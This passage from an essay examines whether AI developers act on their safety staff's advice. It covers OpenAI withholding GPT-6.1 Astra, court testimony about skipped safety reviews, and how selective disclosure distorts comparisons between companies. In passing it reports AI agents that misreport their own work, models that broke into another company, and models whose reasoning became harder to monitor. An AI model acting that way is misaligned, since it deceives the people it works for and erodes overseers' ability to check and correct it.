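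Safety problems can also be bad for business. A company will lose customers if it sells an agent that misreports its own work, so an executive who cared only about profit might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra too. The cases therefore do not show how a developer would treat advice that was very expensive to follow and mainly protected people other than its customers. A stronger test would be a company that kept a profitable product off the market for a year while competitors sold something similar.

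Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings when OpenAI slowed Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI. In September, Amodei still called for the whole industry to slow down. That is evidence of independence from investors, though a slowdown that bound every company would hurt Anthropic's business much less than slowing down alone.

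### Does the system work?

OpenAI staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra, found that it fell short and persuaded the company to withhold it, which company leaders can reasonably cite as proof that the system works. The process worked much less well for the wellbeing council, whose members learned that OpenAI had decided to proceed before hearing their vote. OpenAI tightened its rules on Astra's training only after other models had broken into another company.

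The process also depends on someone asking for the advice. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her its lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with its members (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

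Both women testified about events from before 2025, and OpenAI has since rewritten its procedures. Murati runs a competing AI company and Zilis works for Musk, so neither is a neutral witness. But a count of rejected recommendations could easily miss the conduct they describe, because a reviewer whom nobody consults makes no recommendation to reject.

### Why public cases mislead

The public learns about only some of the advice that staff give, and those cases are not a random sample. Most adopted advice is probably dull. A tester reports a fault, an engineer fixes it before the launch, and neither has any reason to tell a journalist. Refusals also go unseen when nothing goes wrong, or when something does and nobody connects it with the warning. The cases that become public tend to be refusals that led to harm or a lawsuit, and delays that the company wanted credit for. Nolan (2026) observes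 in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI developers alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Differences in what companies and their staff disclose can badly distort a comparison. In an invented example, two companies each receive 1,000 recommendations a year from their safety staff. The first adopts 800 but says little about it, and its employees talk freely. The second adopts 400, publicises its good decisions and frightens its staff into silence.

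| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations adopted | 800 | 400 |
| Share of these that become public | 1% | 4% |
| Recommendations refused | 200 | 600 |
| Share of these that become public | 5% | 1% |
| Public cases of adoption | 8 | 16 |
| Public cases of refusal | 10 | 6 |
| Adoption rate in public | 44% | 73% |
| True adoption rate | 80% | 40% |

The better company looks much worse. Dismissing outspoken staff could even improve a company's apparent record, since fewer refusals would leak.

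Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, partly because it published a post-mortem, its executives testified under oath at a trial, and former employees wrote about their departures. Meta's messages are public because a state sued it. These differences in what became public are little evidence of whether OpenAI and Meta treat staff advice worse than Google, Microsoft or xAI do.

A developer could correct the distortion by numbering the recommendations its safety staff make, recording what it did with each one, and publishing the totals every year. An outside reviewer could check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and ask a few employees whether they had held anything back. The totals would still exclude advice that nobody dared to give, but they would allow a comparison that leaks and announcements do not.

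The table classifies the cases by what each company did, whatever its motive.

| Case | What was the advice, and whose? | Who decided? | What the company did | How outsiders know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' sense that its behaviour was off | OpenAI, which named nobody | Released it, then withdrew it because of how it behaved in use | OpenAI's post-mortem | Not at all before launch |
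| Adult mode, January to March 2026 | The wellbeing council's unanimous opposition | OpenAI's management | Kept working on it, then shelved it with no new date | Press reports and OpenAI's statements | Late, perhaps for other reasons |
| Astra's cyber abilities, August to September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, as the framework required; the staff's own advice is not public | OpenAI's leadership, under the framework | Slowed work, added safeguards and released it | OpenAI's posts | In full, by its own account |
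| Astra's readable reasoning, 2026 | Korbak's warnings about losing the ability to monitor models | OpenAI's leadership, under the framework | Investigated and disclosed the decline, but released the model | Korbak's posts and OpenAI's safety overview | In part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' findings that it fell below the safety standard | OpenAI, which named nobody | Withheld it | Press reports and Jain's explanation | In full |
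| Meta's under-age characters, 2024 | Sinha's and Davis's objections to adults creating them for romance | Zuckerberg, according to employees' messages | Backed a ban, but such characters still appeared in 2025 | Court documents and press tests | In part |
| Meta's parental controls, 2024 | Staff's request that parents be able to turn chatbots off | Zuckerberg, according to employees' messages | Refused, then removed teenagers' access in January 2026 | Court documents and Meta's announcement | Late, by another route |
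| Letter to OpenAI, October 2026 | Three dismissed researchers' requests on assessors, monitoring and open discussion | OpenAI's leadership | Agreed, and said that contracts with assessors were close | The letter and OpenAI's reply | Promised, so too early to classify |
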